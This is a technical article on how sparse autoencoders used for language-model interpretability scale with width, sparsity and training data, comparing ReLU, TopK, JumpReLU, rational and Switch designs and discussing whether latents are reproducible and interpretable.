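Training an SAE that is 16 times wider on GPT-4 takes nearly 100 times the compute, because it also needs about six times as many tokens to converge. Raising k fourfold should add little compute, because the encoder computes every latent's signal either way. But it only moves the SAE along its frontier, and people then have four times as many active latents to interpret on every token. Extra width lowers the frontier, so an error of 0.34 takes about 120 active latents in an SAE with 131,072 latents but only 32 in one with 2.1 million.

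Width also helps more when k is larger, because of the term that multiplies ln k by ln n. At k = 128, each doubling of width removes 14% of the error above the floor instead of 11%.

The formula only works while k is small compared with the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the trends began to depart from the formula at around k = 256. At k = 512, extra width reduced the error much less, and the SAEs had many latents that fired very often.

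### What the floor could be

The floor surprised Gao and colleagues. Language models have one because nobody can predict text perfectly, but an SAE's target is also its input, so a large enough SAE could reconstruct it exactly. They added the floor because the formula fitted substantially better with it. The value of 0.199 is therefore an extrapolation from the widths they trained, and it doesn't contradict the earlier argument that error falls to zero with infinitely many latents.

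Their best guess is that activations contain parts with different amounts of structure, and that error on the least structured parts falls so slowly that it looks like a floor. To test this, they trained SAEs with k = 32 on random noise in 768 dimensions. The error fell with width n as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) on GPT-2 small's activations. Doubling the width therefore removed less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations. So noise could produce an apparent floor, but this test doesn't show that GPT-4's activations contain much noise.

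### Are errors at different widths comparable?

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing errors across widths because a wider SAE can pass more information from encoder to decoder. A rough measure of this is the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active. Picking out one latent takes 17 bits at a width of 2^17 and 21 bits at 2^21. For 32 active latents, ignoring their order, the totals are about 426 and 554 bits. The wider SAE has 30% more bits to describe each activation, so it should have a lower error even if its latents match the subject model's features no better.

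Raising k lengthens the code much more than adding width does. With 131,072 latents and k = 128, identifying the active ones takes about 1,460 bits, and the decoder also receives 128 strengths instead of 32. By this measure, extra width reaches an error of 0.34 with a shorter code.

The improvement from width carries over to the subject model. When Gao and colleagues varied only the width at a fixed L0, the damage to the subject model's predictions followed a clean power law in the squared error. A wider SAE is therefore a better substitute for the activations, whether or not its latents are easier to interpret.

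### Larger models and different layers

The formula's coefficients are for one layer of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup. At k = 32, SAEs trained on larger models had to be wider to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

How quickly error falls with width also depends on the layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (May 2026) studied 844 JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they estimated the width exponent, the power of the width n at which error falls, at an L0 of 50. The exponent starts high at the input, drops to a low point in the middle layers, rises to a peak about five sixths of the way through, and is low again in the final layers.

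Zaher and colleagues think the cause is the shape of the activations. They treat a layer's activations as lying on a surface inside the much larger space, and measure two main properties of it:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which an activation can vary locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it sits in a three-dimensional room.
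- Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat patch.

Higher dimension and greater curvature should both make an SAE's task harder. If latents have to cover a surface, halving the distance between them takes four times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Curvature adds error because sums of a few latents form flat patches, which move away from a curved surface. For example, the gap between a circle of radius 1 and a straight line that touches it at one point is 0.015 ten degrees around the circle and 0.06 at 20 degrees. A circle lies in a plane, so latents that span two dimensions can rebuild it exactly. But if a surface bends through more dimensions than the SAE has active latents, some error will always remain unless the patches are very small.

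In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. Both change gradually with depth, so they might just be proxies for a layer's position. To check, the researchers left out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the remaining ones. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the variation in the left-out layers in one model and 96% in the other, while smooth functions of depth did worse.

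Intrinsic dimension and curvature are strongly correlated in real models. To separate them, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial surfaces in 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on each. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature only 9%. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% of the variation, compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, because these surfaces had at most 16 dimensions, which 32 active latents can easily span.

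Curvature could therefore explain part of the floor, but the evidence from language models is limited. Only three layers in each Gemma model have SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a floor. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors, but with three layers, a given order would occur by chance one time in six. Zaher and colleagues also cite Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark, who found that one part of the error in Gemma 2's middle layers stayed roughly constant while width grew about tenfold. Zaher and colleagues claim only that width reduces the leftover error slowly over the range people can train. They leave open whether that error would persist at infinite width.

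Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to separate the exponent from the error floor, and ignoring a high floor makes the exponent look smaller. In Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 at k = 50, the error above the floor falls as n^(−0.18), but fitting the total error at 16,384 and 131,072 latents with no floor would give an exponent of 0.10. Zaher and colleagues note that their peak exponent for Gemma, about 0.15, is within about 0.03 of the 0.18. But their figure also assumes no floor, so the comparable figure for GPT-4 is 0.10, and error falls faster in Gemma. That would fit the finding that larger subject models scale worse.

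The number of training tokens also varied with width across the Gemma Scope SAEs, so the exponents describe this collection of SAEs and could have been different if every SAE had been trained to convergence.

### How many tokens does an SAE need?

The number of tokens needed for convergence grows as about n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, but these exponents are rough estimates. Gao and colleagues call the individual fits noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the results depend on the learning rate and they tried only a few rates. On GPT-2 small, early layers needed noticeably more tokens than later ones.

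This pattern can't continue forever. With k fixed, each token trains the same number of latents at any width. If an SAE gets 16 times wider and trains on six times as many tokens, the average latent is active on only 38% as many tokens as before. At some width, latents would have almost no examples to learn from, so the number of tokens would have to grow faster.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much worse an SAE gets when trained on far fewer tokens. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, with widths of 16,384 and 65,536. For each full run on 500 million activations, they trained smaller runs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million, drawn by keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each batch of newly processed text. A sample of 5 million therefore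 comes from a much wider range of text than 5 million consecutive tokens would. This sampling saves little computation on the subject model, which still has to process the whole stream.

Their measure of reconstruction was loss recovered, and most of it was in place early. The table shows the share of loss that BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B failed to recover:

| Training activations | 16,384 latents, k = 80 | 65,536 latents, k = 80 | 16,384 latents, k = 160 |
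|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 50 million | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 500 million | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The first tenfold increase in data helped much more than the next one, though the gaps look small when measured by loss recovered. In the first column, the SAE trained on 5 million activations recovered 97.9% of the loss, against 98.7% with the full data, but it left about 60% more of the loss unrecovered (2.1% against 1.3%).

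The same table also suggests that width and data work together. Quadrupling the width made almost no difference with 5 million activations, but with 500 million it reduced the unrecovered loss from 1.3% to 1.0%. Doubling k helped more than quadrupling the width at every data size. In the GPT-4 formula, quadrupling the width helps more. The formula predicts an error of 0.45 at 16,384 latents and k = 80, which falls to 0.42 if k is doubled or to 0.39 if the width is quadrupled instead. But it describes squared error in converged SAEs on another subject model, so the two results need not agree. The smallest differences in the table are also close to the precision of the reported figures.

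Other scores didn't rise steadily with data. Ghosh and colleagues ran the tests in SAEBench, a public benchmark suite for SAEs. These include sparse probing (how well a single latent detects a chosen concept), automated interpretability (how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires), and RAVEL (whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves others alone). For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and k = 80, the results were:

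| Training activations | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.732 | 0.815 | 0.555 |
| 25 million | 0.787 | 0.833 | 0.540 |
| 50 million | 0.729 | 0.835 | 0.578 |
| 500 million | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.573 |

The sparse probing score fell by 0.058 between 25 and 50 million activations, which is more than the difference between the smallest and largest runs. Each setting was run only once, so we can't tell how much of this is noise.

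The comparison is clearer for ReLU SAEs, which had 12 pairs on Gemma-2-2B. On average, the full runs of 500 million activations beat those with 5 million by 0.018 on sparse probing and 0.020 on automated interpretability. Both differences were statistically significant, but they mostly disappeared when the shorter runs had 50 million activations. Feature absorption got worse with more data. On measures like the first two, 50 million activations seem to do nearly as well as 500 million at these widths. This may not hold for SAEs with millions of latents, which need more tokens to converge.

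The choice of activations mattered too. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples whose activations they picked to be as far apart as possible. The spread-out samples led to worse reconstruction but better automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons. However, the SAEs trained on them tended to have fewer active latents. For BatchTopK with k = 80 and 5 million activations, L0 was 51 with the spread-out sample and 80 with the random one. A lower L0 usually makes reconstruction worse and latents easier to describe, so it could explain much of the difference.

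### Did the smaller runs take as many training steps?

Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of optimisation steps the same for every data size, so that only the data changed. They also say that training used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements conflict, because at that batch size 500 million activations provide about 244,000 steps and 5 million provide about 2,400. Training for 244,000 steps on 5 million activations would use each one about 100 times.

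The L0 values suggest that the smallest runs took more than 2,400 steps. According to the paper, training phased in the sparsity penalty over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would have ended with the penalty at about half strength and should have a much higher L0 than a full run. For the ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the full run with the strongest penalty, 0.06, had an L0 of 84, and the full run with half that penalty had an L0 of 271. The smallest run with a penalty of 0.06 had an L0 of 83. Either it took many more than 2,400 steps, or the researchers used a shorter warm-up than the paper describes.

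The paper doesn't make clear which of these happened. If every run took the same number of steps, the experiment shows what an SAE loses by seeing less varied data. If not, the smallest runs also had a hundredth of the training, and some of their shortcomings may come from stopping early. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know how well a small run performs, but it matters a lot for explaining why the small and full runs learned different latents.

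### Do two runs learn the same latents?

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents. In the colour plane from earlier, one SAE could have latents for red, green and blue, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could have latents for yellow, cyan and magenta, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. With a good enough encoder, either can rebuild any point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents. Yet each latent is at least 60 degrees from every latent in the other SAE.

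Sparsity can make one SAE better than the other, depending on the data. When most activations are pure red, green or blue, the first SAE needs one active latent where the other needs two, so training should favour it. When all hues are equally common, neither SAE is better and the result may depend on the random starting weights. Reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Agreement between runs is therefore a stricter test, and it matters to anyone who wants to treat a particular latent as a discovery about the subject model.

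To measure agreement, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a smaller run with one in the full run. They chose the pairs that gave the highest total cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as strictly matched if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which sounds generous, but two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The shares of strictly matched latents were:

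| Subject model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share rose from 2% to 29%, while loss recovered rose by less than one percentage point. Many of the other latents had a recognisable partner. Even with 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but the directions were too far apart to count as strict matches. Partners like these can still have quite different meanings. In one pair with a similarity of around 0.5, a language model described one latent as responding to medical topics and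 the other to mathematical expressions and code.

Even these rates may overstate how often latents match across fully independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 latents, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. If so, latents that hardly moved during training would match automatically. This might also explain why ReLU, the oldest design, has the highest rates, since it tends to leave more latents dead.

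The tables also don't include a second run on 500 million activations with different starting weights, so we can't tell how high the rates could go. If two such runs shared only 40% of their latents, a rate of 29% would be most of what more data could achieve.

Other research suggests that the ceiling is well below 100%. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different features when their random seeds differ. More data alone wouldn't remove this disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that training runs on a random sample and on the full data will converge on the same latents as the data grows, but only if training finds the best possible SAE and there is just one best set of latents. The colour example breaks the last condition when all hues are equally common.

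Two other papers, as described by Ghosh and colleagues, make the disagreement between SAEs look less serious. Michael Lan and colleagues (2024) found that SAE features span similar spaces, even in different language models. In the colour example, both SAEs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), found that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that reappear in other runs. If so, the instability comes mostly from runs learning different directions within the same subspace, and counting every latent equally exaggerates how much two SAEs differ.

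Someone who replaces activations with an SAE's reconstruction can mostly ignore which directions the SAE learned, but they matter when naming a single latent and drawing conclusions from it, because another run might divide up the same subspace differently. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks for work that interprets individual latents. These checks require at least one more training run.

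## How much extra width is a better design worth?

We can compare a better design with extra width using the width-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the older design must be widened to match the newer one's reconstruction error at the same L0. If a new design with 10,000 latents has the same error as an old one with 40,000, and both have an L0 of 80, the gain is 4.

Over a limited range of widths, error is roughly proportional to n^(−a) for some small exponent a. If both errors come from SAEs of the same width, then

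Gain = (old error / new error)^(1/a)

With a = 0.1, quadrupling the width removes only 13% of the error. A design with 10% less error is then worth 2.9 times the width, and one with 40% less is worth about 165 times. Because a is so small, modest differences in error correspond to huge differences in width, and any gain that depends on widths nobody has trained is very uncertain. If the old design's error has a floor and the new design is already below it, the old design can't match the new one at any width.

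Errors at different widths are not strictly comparable, but here the wider SAE always has the older design, so the comparison favors that design.

### One collection of autoencoders, measured the same way

The papers that introduced each design used different subject models, widths and training budgets, so we can't take these gains from them. The SAEBench collection is better suited because Karvonen and colleagues trained every design at widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 on the same 500 million tokens. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) remeasured the collection's ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on about 4 million tokens of text, as baselines for their own design.

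The table shows the squared error of the SAEs whose target L0 was about 80, with their actual L0 in brackets. The units differ between the two subject models, so errors can only be compared within one model.

| Subject model | Design | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 2.547 (85) | 2.006 (111) | 1.664 (127) |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 2.004 (84) | 1.634 (86) | 1.418 (86) |
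| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 2.067 (80) | 1.664 (80) | 1.416 (80) |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 3.04 (79) | 2.51 (103–110) | 2.18 (114–121) |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 1.98 (75) | 1.85 (68) | 1.71 (70) |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 1.91 (80) | 1.59 (80) | 1.41 (80) |

The two ranges for Pythia are estimates, because the published table leaves those cells blank. Yin and colleagues retrained each of these SAEs with their own design and kept L0 close to the original value. The retrained versions of the two ReLU SAEs have L0 values of 104 and 115. According to the paper, a retrained SAE has at most 1% more active latents than the original and, for ReLU SAEs of these widths, at most 5% fewer, which gives the ranges above.

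### From ReLU to TopK

On Gemma, a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents has exactly the same error as a ReLU SAE with 65,536, which is four times as wide. But the ReLU SAE uses 127 active latents per token, while TopK uses 80. With only 80, the ReLU SAE's error would be higher, so it would need to be more than four times as wide to match TopK. Extending the trend from the denser ReLU SAEs suggests an error of about 1.9 at 80 active latents, which would mean ReLU needs more than ten times the width.

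A pair of autoencoders with higher L0 gives a firmer lower bound on how much extra width the better design is worth. TopK with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 320 has an error of 1.020, while ReLU with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 474 has an error of 1.120. ReLU's error is higher despite four times the width and nearly 50% more active latents.

For the narrowest Gemma SAEs, switching from ReLU to TopK is worth less than a sixteenfold widening. The ReLU SAE with 65,536 latents and a target L0 of about 40 has an error of 1.988, while the TopK SAE with 4,096 latents has an error of 2.067, even with an L0 of 80.

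On Pythia the gain is much larger. TopK with 4,096 latents has an error of 1.91, while ReLU still has an error of 2.18 with 16 times as many latents (65,536) and more of them active. At an L0 of 80, interpolating between neighbouring ReLU SAEs gives errors of about 3.03, 2.74 and 2.45, so each quadrupling of the width removes only about a tenth of the error. If that trend continued, ReLU would need about 400 times the width to match TopK, or 1.7 million latents. But 500 million tokens are unlikely to be enough to train that many latents, so I would conclude only that ReLU needs more than 16 times the width.

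Prediction loss gives the same ranking. On Gemma, the reconstruction from TopK with 16,384 latents raises the subject model's loss by 0.125, compared with 0.156 for the ReLU SAE with the same squared error. On Pythia, TopK with 4,096 latents raises it by 0.222, and ReLU with 65,536 latents raises it by 0.246.

### Repairing a ReLU autoencoder after training

The baseline in these comparisons is an ordinary ReLU SAE, and much of its disadvantage turns out to be cheap to fix. The design that Yin and colleagues propose replaces the fixed activation function with one that training can reshape:

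z = C_out × max(0, P(h / C_in) / Q(h / C_in))

Here h is a latent's signal after the bias, P is a polynomial of degree 9, and Q is a polynomial of degree 8 in the absolute value of its input that never falls below 1. The design is named after rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials. They can bend sharply enough to approximate a jump. All latents share one curve, so the design adds 18 coefficients and two scales in total.

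The method starts from a finished SAE. For a ReLU SAE, the curve starts as a straight line with the cut-off at zero, so the new SAE is initially identical to the old one. For JumpReLU and TopK, the researchers rescale the latents so that all thresholds coincide, then fit a steep curve that comes within 1–3% of the original SAE's error. They then retrain all the weights together on 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the original training data, with a penalty that keeps L0 near its old value.

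On Pythia, this lowers the error of the ReLU SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 79 from 3.04 to 2.12, which closes about 80% of the gap to TopK. The new error is also slightly lower than the 2.18 of the ReLU SAE with sixteen times as many latents. A run takes about twenty minutes on one consumer graphics card, with up to three repeats to get L0 right.

Extra training explains little of this. When Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure on a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 122 but kept the curve straight, the error fell only from 2.60 to 2.54. With a trainable curve, it fell to 1.69. The straight-curve retraining had no L1 penalty either, so removing the penalty for 20 million tokens was evidently not enough to reduce the error much. A ReLU SAE's bias still weakens true signals along with false ones. The trained curve developed a smooth jump at zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU.

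### Small steps after TopK

Once an SAE has a proper cut-off, further changes to the activation function are worth far less extra width. On Gemma, JumpReLU and TopK have nearly the same error. At 16,384 latents, JumpReLU's error is lower, 1.634 against 1.664, but it also has six more active latents per token (L0). Raising TopK's L0 from 80 to 86 to match would bring its error to about 1.63. With L0 matched in the same way, JumpReLU's error is about 2% lower at 4,096 latents, and TopK's is about 2% lower at 65,536.

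Across the wider collection, Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences between designs when L0 was below 100. BatchTopK was best on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, with ReLU last. When L0 was between 100 and 500, most of the newer designs were about equal, and ReLU was still behind.

The rational activation also adds little to TopK. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, it lowers the error from 1.664 to 1.660 on Gemma and from 1.59 to 1.57 on Pythia. Judging by how much TopK improves between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, making TopK about 2% wider on Gemma and 16% wider on Pythia would lower the error as much. The Pythia figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 24%, because the published errors have only two decimals. On Gemma, the difference of 0.004 is no larger than the spread Yin and colleagues report between repeated runs of another rational SAE trained from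 TopK.

The rational version usually had a lower error than the original. On Pythia, it did better in 32 of 36 comparisons with JumpReLU and TopK, tied in three and did worse in one. On Gemma, it did better in 27 of 36. Its relative advantage grows with L0. For TopK with 4,096 latents on Pythia, the reduction in error rises from 0.6% at an L0 of 20 to 13.3% at 640, but at that L0 the SAE already recovers 99.9% of the loss, so there is little left to improve.

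Yin and colleagues also prove that the advantage over TopK is at least gk − c√k. The term gk is the gain from a better curve on the k active latents, and c√k is the penalty for replacing an exact count with a threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. For large k, the first term is larger. The proof assumes that TopK's errors depend on signal strength in a way that a shared curve can correct, and the constants g and c differ between SAEs. It therefore explains why the gain might grow with L0 but doesn't predict its size.

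### Width that never gets used

On Pythia, JumpReLU falls behind as the SAEs get wider, and the share of live latents explains why. Here a latent counts as live if it fires at least once on the 4 million test tokens.

| Design | Width | Share alive | Live latents | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | 87.9% | 3,600 | 75 | 1.98 |
| JumpReLU | 16,384 | 51.3% | 8,400 | 68 | 1.85 |
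| JumpReLU | 65,536 | 24.2% | 15,900 | 70 | 1.71 |
| TopK | 16,384 | 99.3% | 16,300 | 80 | 1.59 |
| TopK | 65,536 | 79.6% | 52,200 | 80 | 1.41 |

JumpReLU with 65,536 latents has a higher error than TopK with 16,384. Part of the gap comes from L0, but even at an L0 of 70, the TopK SAE would have an error of about 1.67. The two SAEs have almost the same number of live latents, and almost the same error at the same L0. JumpReLU's activation function may therefore be about as good as TopK's, with most of its added width wasted.

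Whether an SAE can use its extra width can depend on an auxiliary loss during training. TopK SAEs normally use one called AuxK to keep latents alive, and Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with many dead latents had substantially higher error. Yin and colleagues use a similar loss. Without it, their widest SAEs with an L0 of 640 or more ended up with only 8–37% of latents alive.

Reviving latents late in training seems to help much less. Yin and colleagues retrained a JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 latents on Pythia, using the auxiliary loss and a fixed curve. The share of live latents rose from 81% to 99.9%, but the error fell only from 1.34 to 1.33. A latent counts as live if it fires even once in 4 million tokens, which it can do without contributing much to the reconstruction.

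The original paper's results on Gemma 2 9B showed that JumpReLU doesn't always have this problem. In the SAEBench collection, 99.6% of JumpReLU latents on Gemma-2-2B were alive at a width of 4,096, and 67% at 65,536. A gain measured on one subject model may therefore come as much from training settings that suited that model as from the design.

### From width to compute

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much training compute the old design would need to match the new one. With the number of tokens fixed, compute grows in proportion to width, as it did in SAEBench, so a width-equivalent gain of 4 is also a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

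If tokens instead grow as n^0.6, the rate needed for convergence on GPT-2 small, compute grows as n^1.6:

| Extra width | Compute with fixed tokens | Compute with tokens growing as n^0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 times | 9 times |
| 16 times | 16 times | 84 times |

The last column doesn't measure TopK's compute-equivalent gain in SAEBench, because the ReLU SAEs used to find the matching widths all trained on 500 million tokens. By the same n^0.6 rule, an SAE with 65,536 latents needs about five times as many tokens as one with 4,096. With more tokens, the wide ReLU SAEs would probably have had lower errors, so less width would have been enough to match TopK. The nine-fold increase in compute applies if ReLU still needs four times the width when both SAEs train to convergence, which SAEBench didn't test. Karvonen and colleagues followed SAEs with 16,384 latents through training, and many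 scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens, so the effect of training on more tokens may be modest at that width.

These figures leave out the small amount of extra compute that the new designs need, for AuxK for example, and the compute used to produce activations with the subject model. On Gemma-2-2B, running the first half of the layers takes about 2 billion operations per token. Training an SAE on the result takes about 0.45 billion operations with 16,384 latents and 1.8 billion with 65,536. Quadrupling the width therefore raises the total by only about 60%, unless many SAEs share the same activations. Yin and colleagues report that producing activations was also the most compute-intensive part of their retraining. For small SAEs, a large saving in the autoencoder's compute may hardly reduce the total, whereas with millions of latents the autoencoder accounts for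 most of it.

### Making width cheaper

Some improvements reduce the compute needed to train an SAE of a given width without moving the frontier. Training an SAE takes six large matrix multiplications per step, three for the encoder and three for the decoder, which gives the factor of 12 in the compute formula. Only k latents are active on each token, so most of this work multiplies by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the zeros in five of the six. The encoder still has to compute every latent's signal to find the largest ones, so the saving can't exceed a factor of six.

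Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce this remaining cost too. Their Switch SAE borrows an idea from large language models that are split into "experts", of which only some run on each token. It works as follows:

1. The latents are in N groups, each of which is a small TopK SAE with its own encoder and decoder.
2. A router, which is one small matrix, gives each group a probability based on the activation.
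3. Only the group with the highest probability processes the activation.
4. The SAE multiplies that group's output by its probability, so that training can also adjust the router.

An extra term in the loss encourages the router to use all groups equally often. With 24,576 latents in 16 groups, each token passes through only 1,536 latents, so processing it takes about a sixteenth as much compute.

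Mudide and colleagues trained Switch and TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens for each. At k = 32, a Switch SAE could often reach the same error as a TopK SAE with about a tenth of the compute. Switch SAEs with 24,576 latents in each group used about as much compute per token as a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents in total, and they had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error than ReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

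Switch SAEs do worse than TopK SAEs at equal total width, so their width-equivalent gain over TopK is below 1, even though their compute-equivalent gain is about 10. Someone short of compute would choose a Switch SAE, but someone who has to inspect every latent would get more from a TopK SAE of the same size.

Part of the loss comes from duplication. A common feature can occur in activations that go to different groups, and each group then needs its own copy. In the Switch SAEs, 5–10% of latents had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), while almost none did in the TopK SAEs. The gap at equal width narrowed as the SAEs grew, and Mudide and colleagues expect it to matter little in very large ones.

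The gap between Switch and TopK SAEs also depends on where the activations come from. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a Switch SAE with eight groups explained 95.5% of the variance, against 96.1% for TopK at the same width of 65,536. On the attention output of layer 8 in GPT-2, Switch explained 80.3% of the variance and recovered 84.8% of the loss, against 84.6% and 93.8% for TopK. The tenfold saving was measured on the residual stream and may not hold elsewhere.

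### Why the gain depends on scale

So far each gain has been a single number, but the number itself changes with width. At an L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that error falls faster with width for TopK than for ReLU. Suppose the old design's error is A × n^(−a) and the new design's is B × n^(−b). Setting the two errors equal gives

Gain = (A / B)^(1/a) × n^(b/a − 1)

If b equals a, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every width. If b is larger, the gain grows with n, so a test on small SAEs underestimates the new design's gain in large ones.

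The Pythia SAEs show the same pattern. Using the interpolated ReLU errors at an L0 of 80, the effects are:

| Change | Starting from | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU to TopK | 4,096 latents | 37% |
| ReLU to TopK | 65,536 latents | 42% |
| 16 times the width | ReLU | 19% |
| 16 times the width | TopK | 26% |

These values correspond to a of about 0.08 and b of about 0.11, so each quadrupling of the width would raise the gain by a factor of about 1.8, and the total improvement doesn't divide neatly into a part due to design and a part due to width. Sixteen times the width looks more valuable to a researcher who has already switched to TopK than to one still using ReLU.

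TopK's error falls faster than ReLU's only between 4,096 and 16,384 latents. Over that step, TopK's error falls by 17% and ReLU's by about 10%. From 16,384 to 65,536, both fall by about 11%. TopK's share of dead latents rises from under 1% to 20% over this second step, which may be why its error no longer falls faster than ReLU's. Three widths are too few to tell whether TopK's advantage would have kept growing if those latents had stayed active.

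## Does more width or better reconstruction give more interpretable latents?

The simplest argument for width is that an SAE with 16,384 latents can't have a separate latent for each of 100,000 concepts, whatever its design. A better activation function may make each latent more accurate, but it doesn't add latents.

### How rare can a concept be and still get a latent?

Templeton and colleagues checked how many concepts their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet covered. They gave the model a phrase that names a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Coverage grew with width but was incomplete even with 34 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet the researchers found latents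 for only about 60%.

They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and compared coverage with how often each word occurs in text like the SAEs' training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. This frequency was roughly once in a million tokens for the narrowest SAE and once in 12 million for the widest. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents.

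Only live latents count here, so a training method that prevents dead latents can provide some of the benefit of extra width. If all 34 million latents in the widest SAE had been alive, the threshold under this rule would have been about one occurrence per 34 million tokens.

A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. They also can't tell whether the SAE missed rare concepts because those concepts seldom appeared in its own training data or because they seldom appeared in Claude's.

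### OpenAI's measures of latent quality

Gao and colleagues tested whether the latents themselves get better as an SAE gets wider. Besides the damage to the subject model's predictions, they used three measures on GPT-2 small:

- **Probe loss.** For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, they found the single latent whose signal best predicts the answer. A low loss means that some latent matches the concept well.
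- **Explainability.** A program called Neuron to Graph describes each latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. The researchers checked how well these patterns predict where the latent fires.
- **Ablation sparsity.** They switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely this changed GPT-2's scores for possible next tokens. A latent with a specific role should change few of them.

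All three measures generally improved with width. Raising k had mixed effects. The token patterns became worse explanations, switching off a latent had more specific effects, and probe loss first improved and then got worse. Switching off a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for switching off a single coordinate of the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the latents' activations with values predicted from the token patterns, and ran GPT-2 on the resulting reconstruction. GPT-2 predicted text better when the SAE was wider and sparser, so the explanations for wide SAEs captured more of what GPT-2 uses.

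These results have some weaknesses. A wider SAE has more latents to choose from for each task, so its best probe loss could be slightly lower by chance. Token patterns can describe only simple latents. A large share of randomly chosen activations still didn't fit a single clear meaning, especially in the SAEs for GPT-4.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Some of the extra latents in a wider SAE represent new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger SAEs that had no counterpart in the smallest. Other extra latents subdivide a concept that the narrower SAE already had, which researchers call feature splitting. One San Francisco latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE, which had 1 million latents, became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The SAE collection released with *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes a set with widths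 from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents so that other researchers can study feature splitting.

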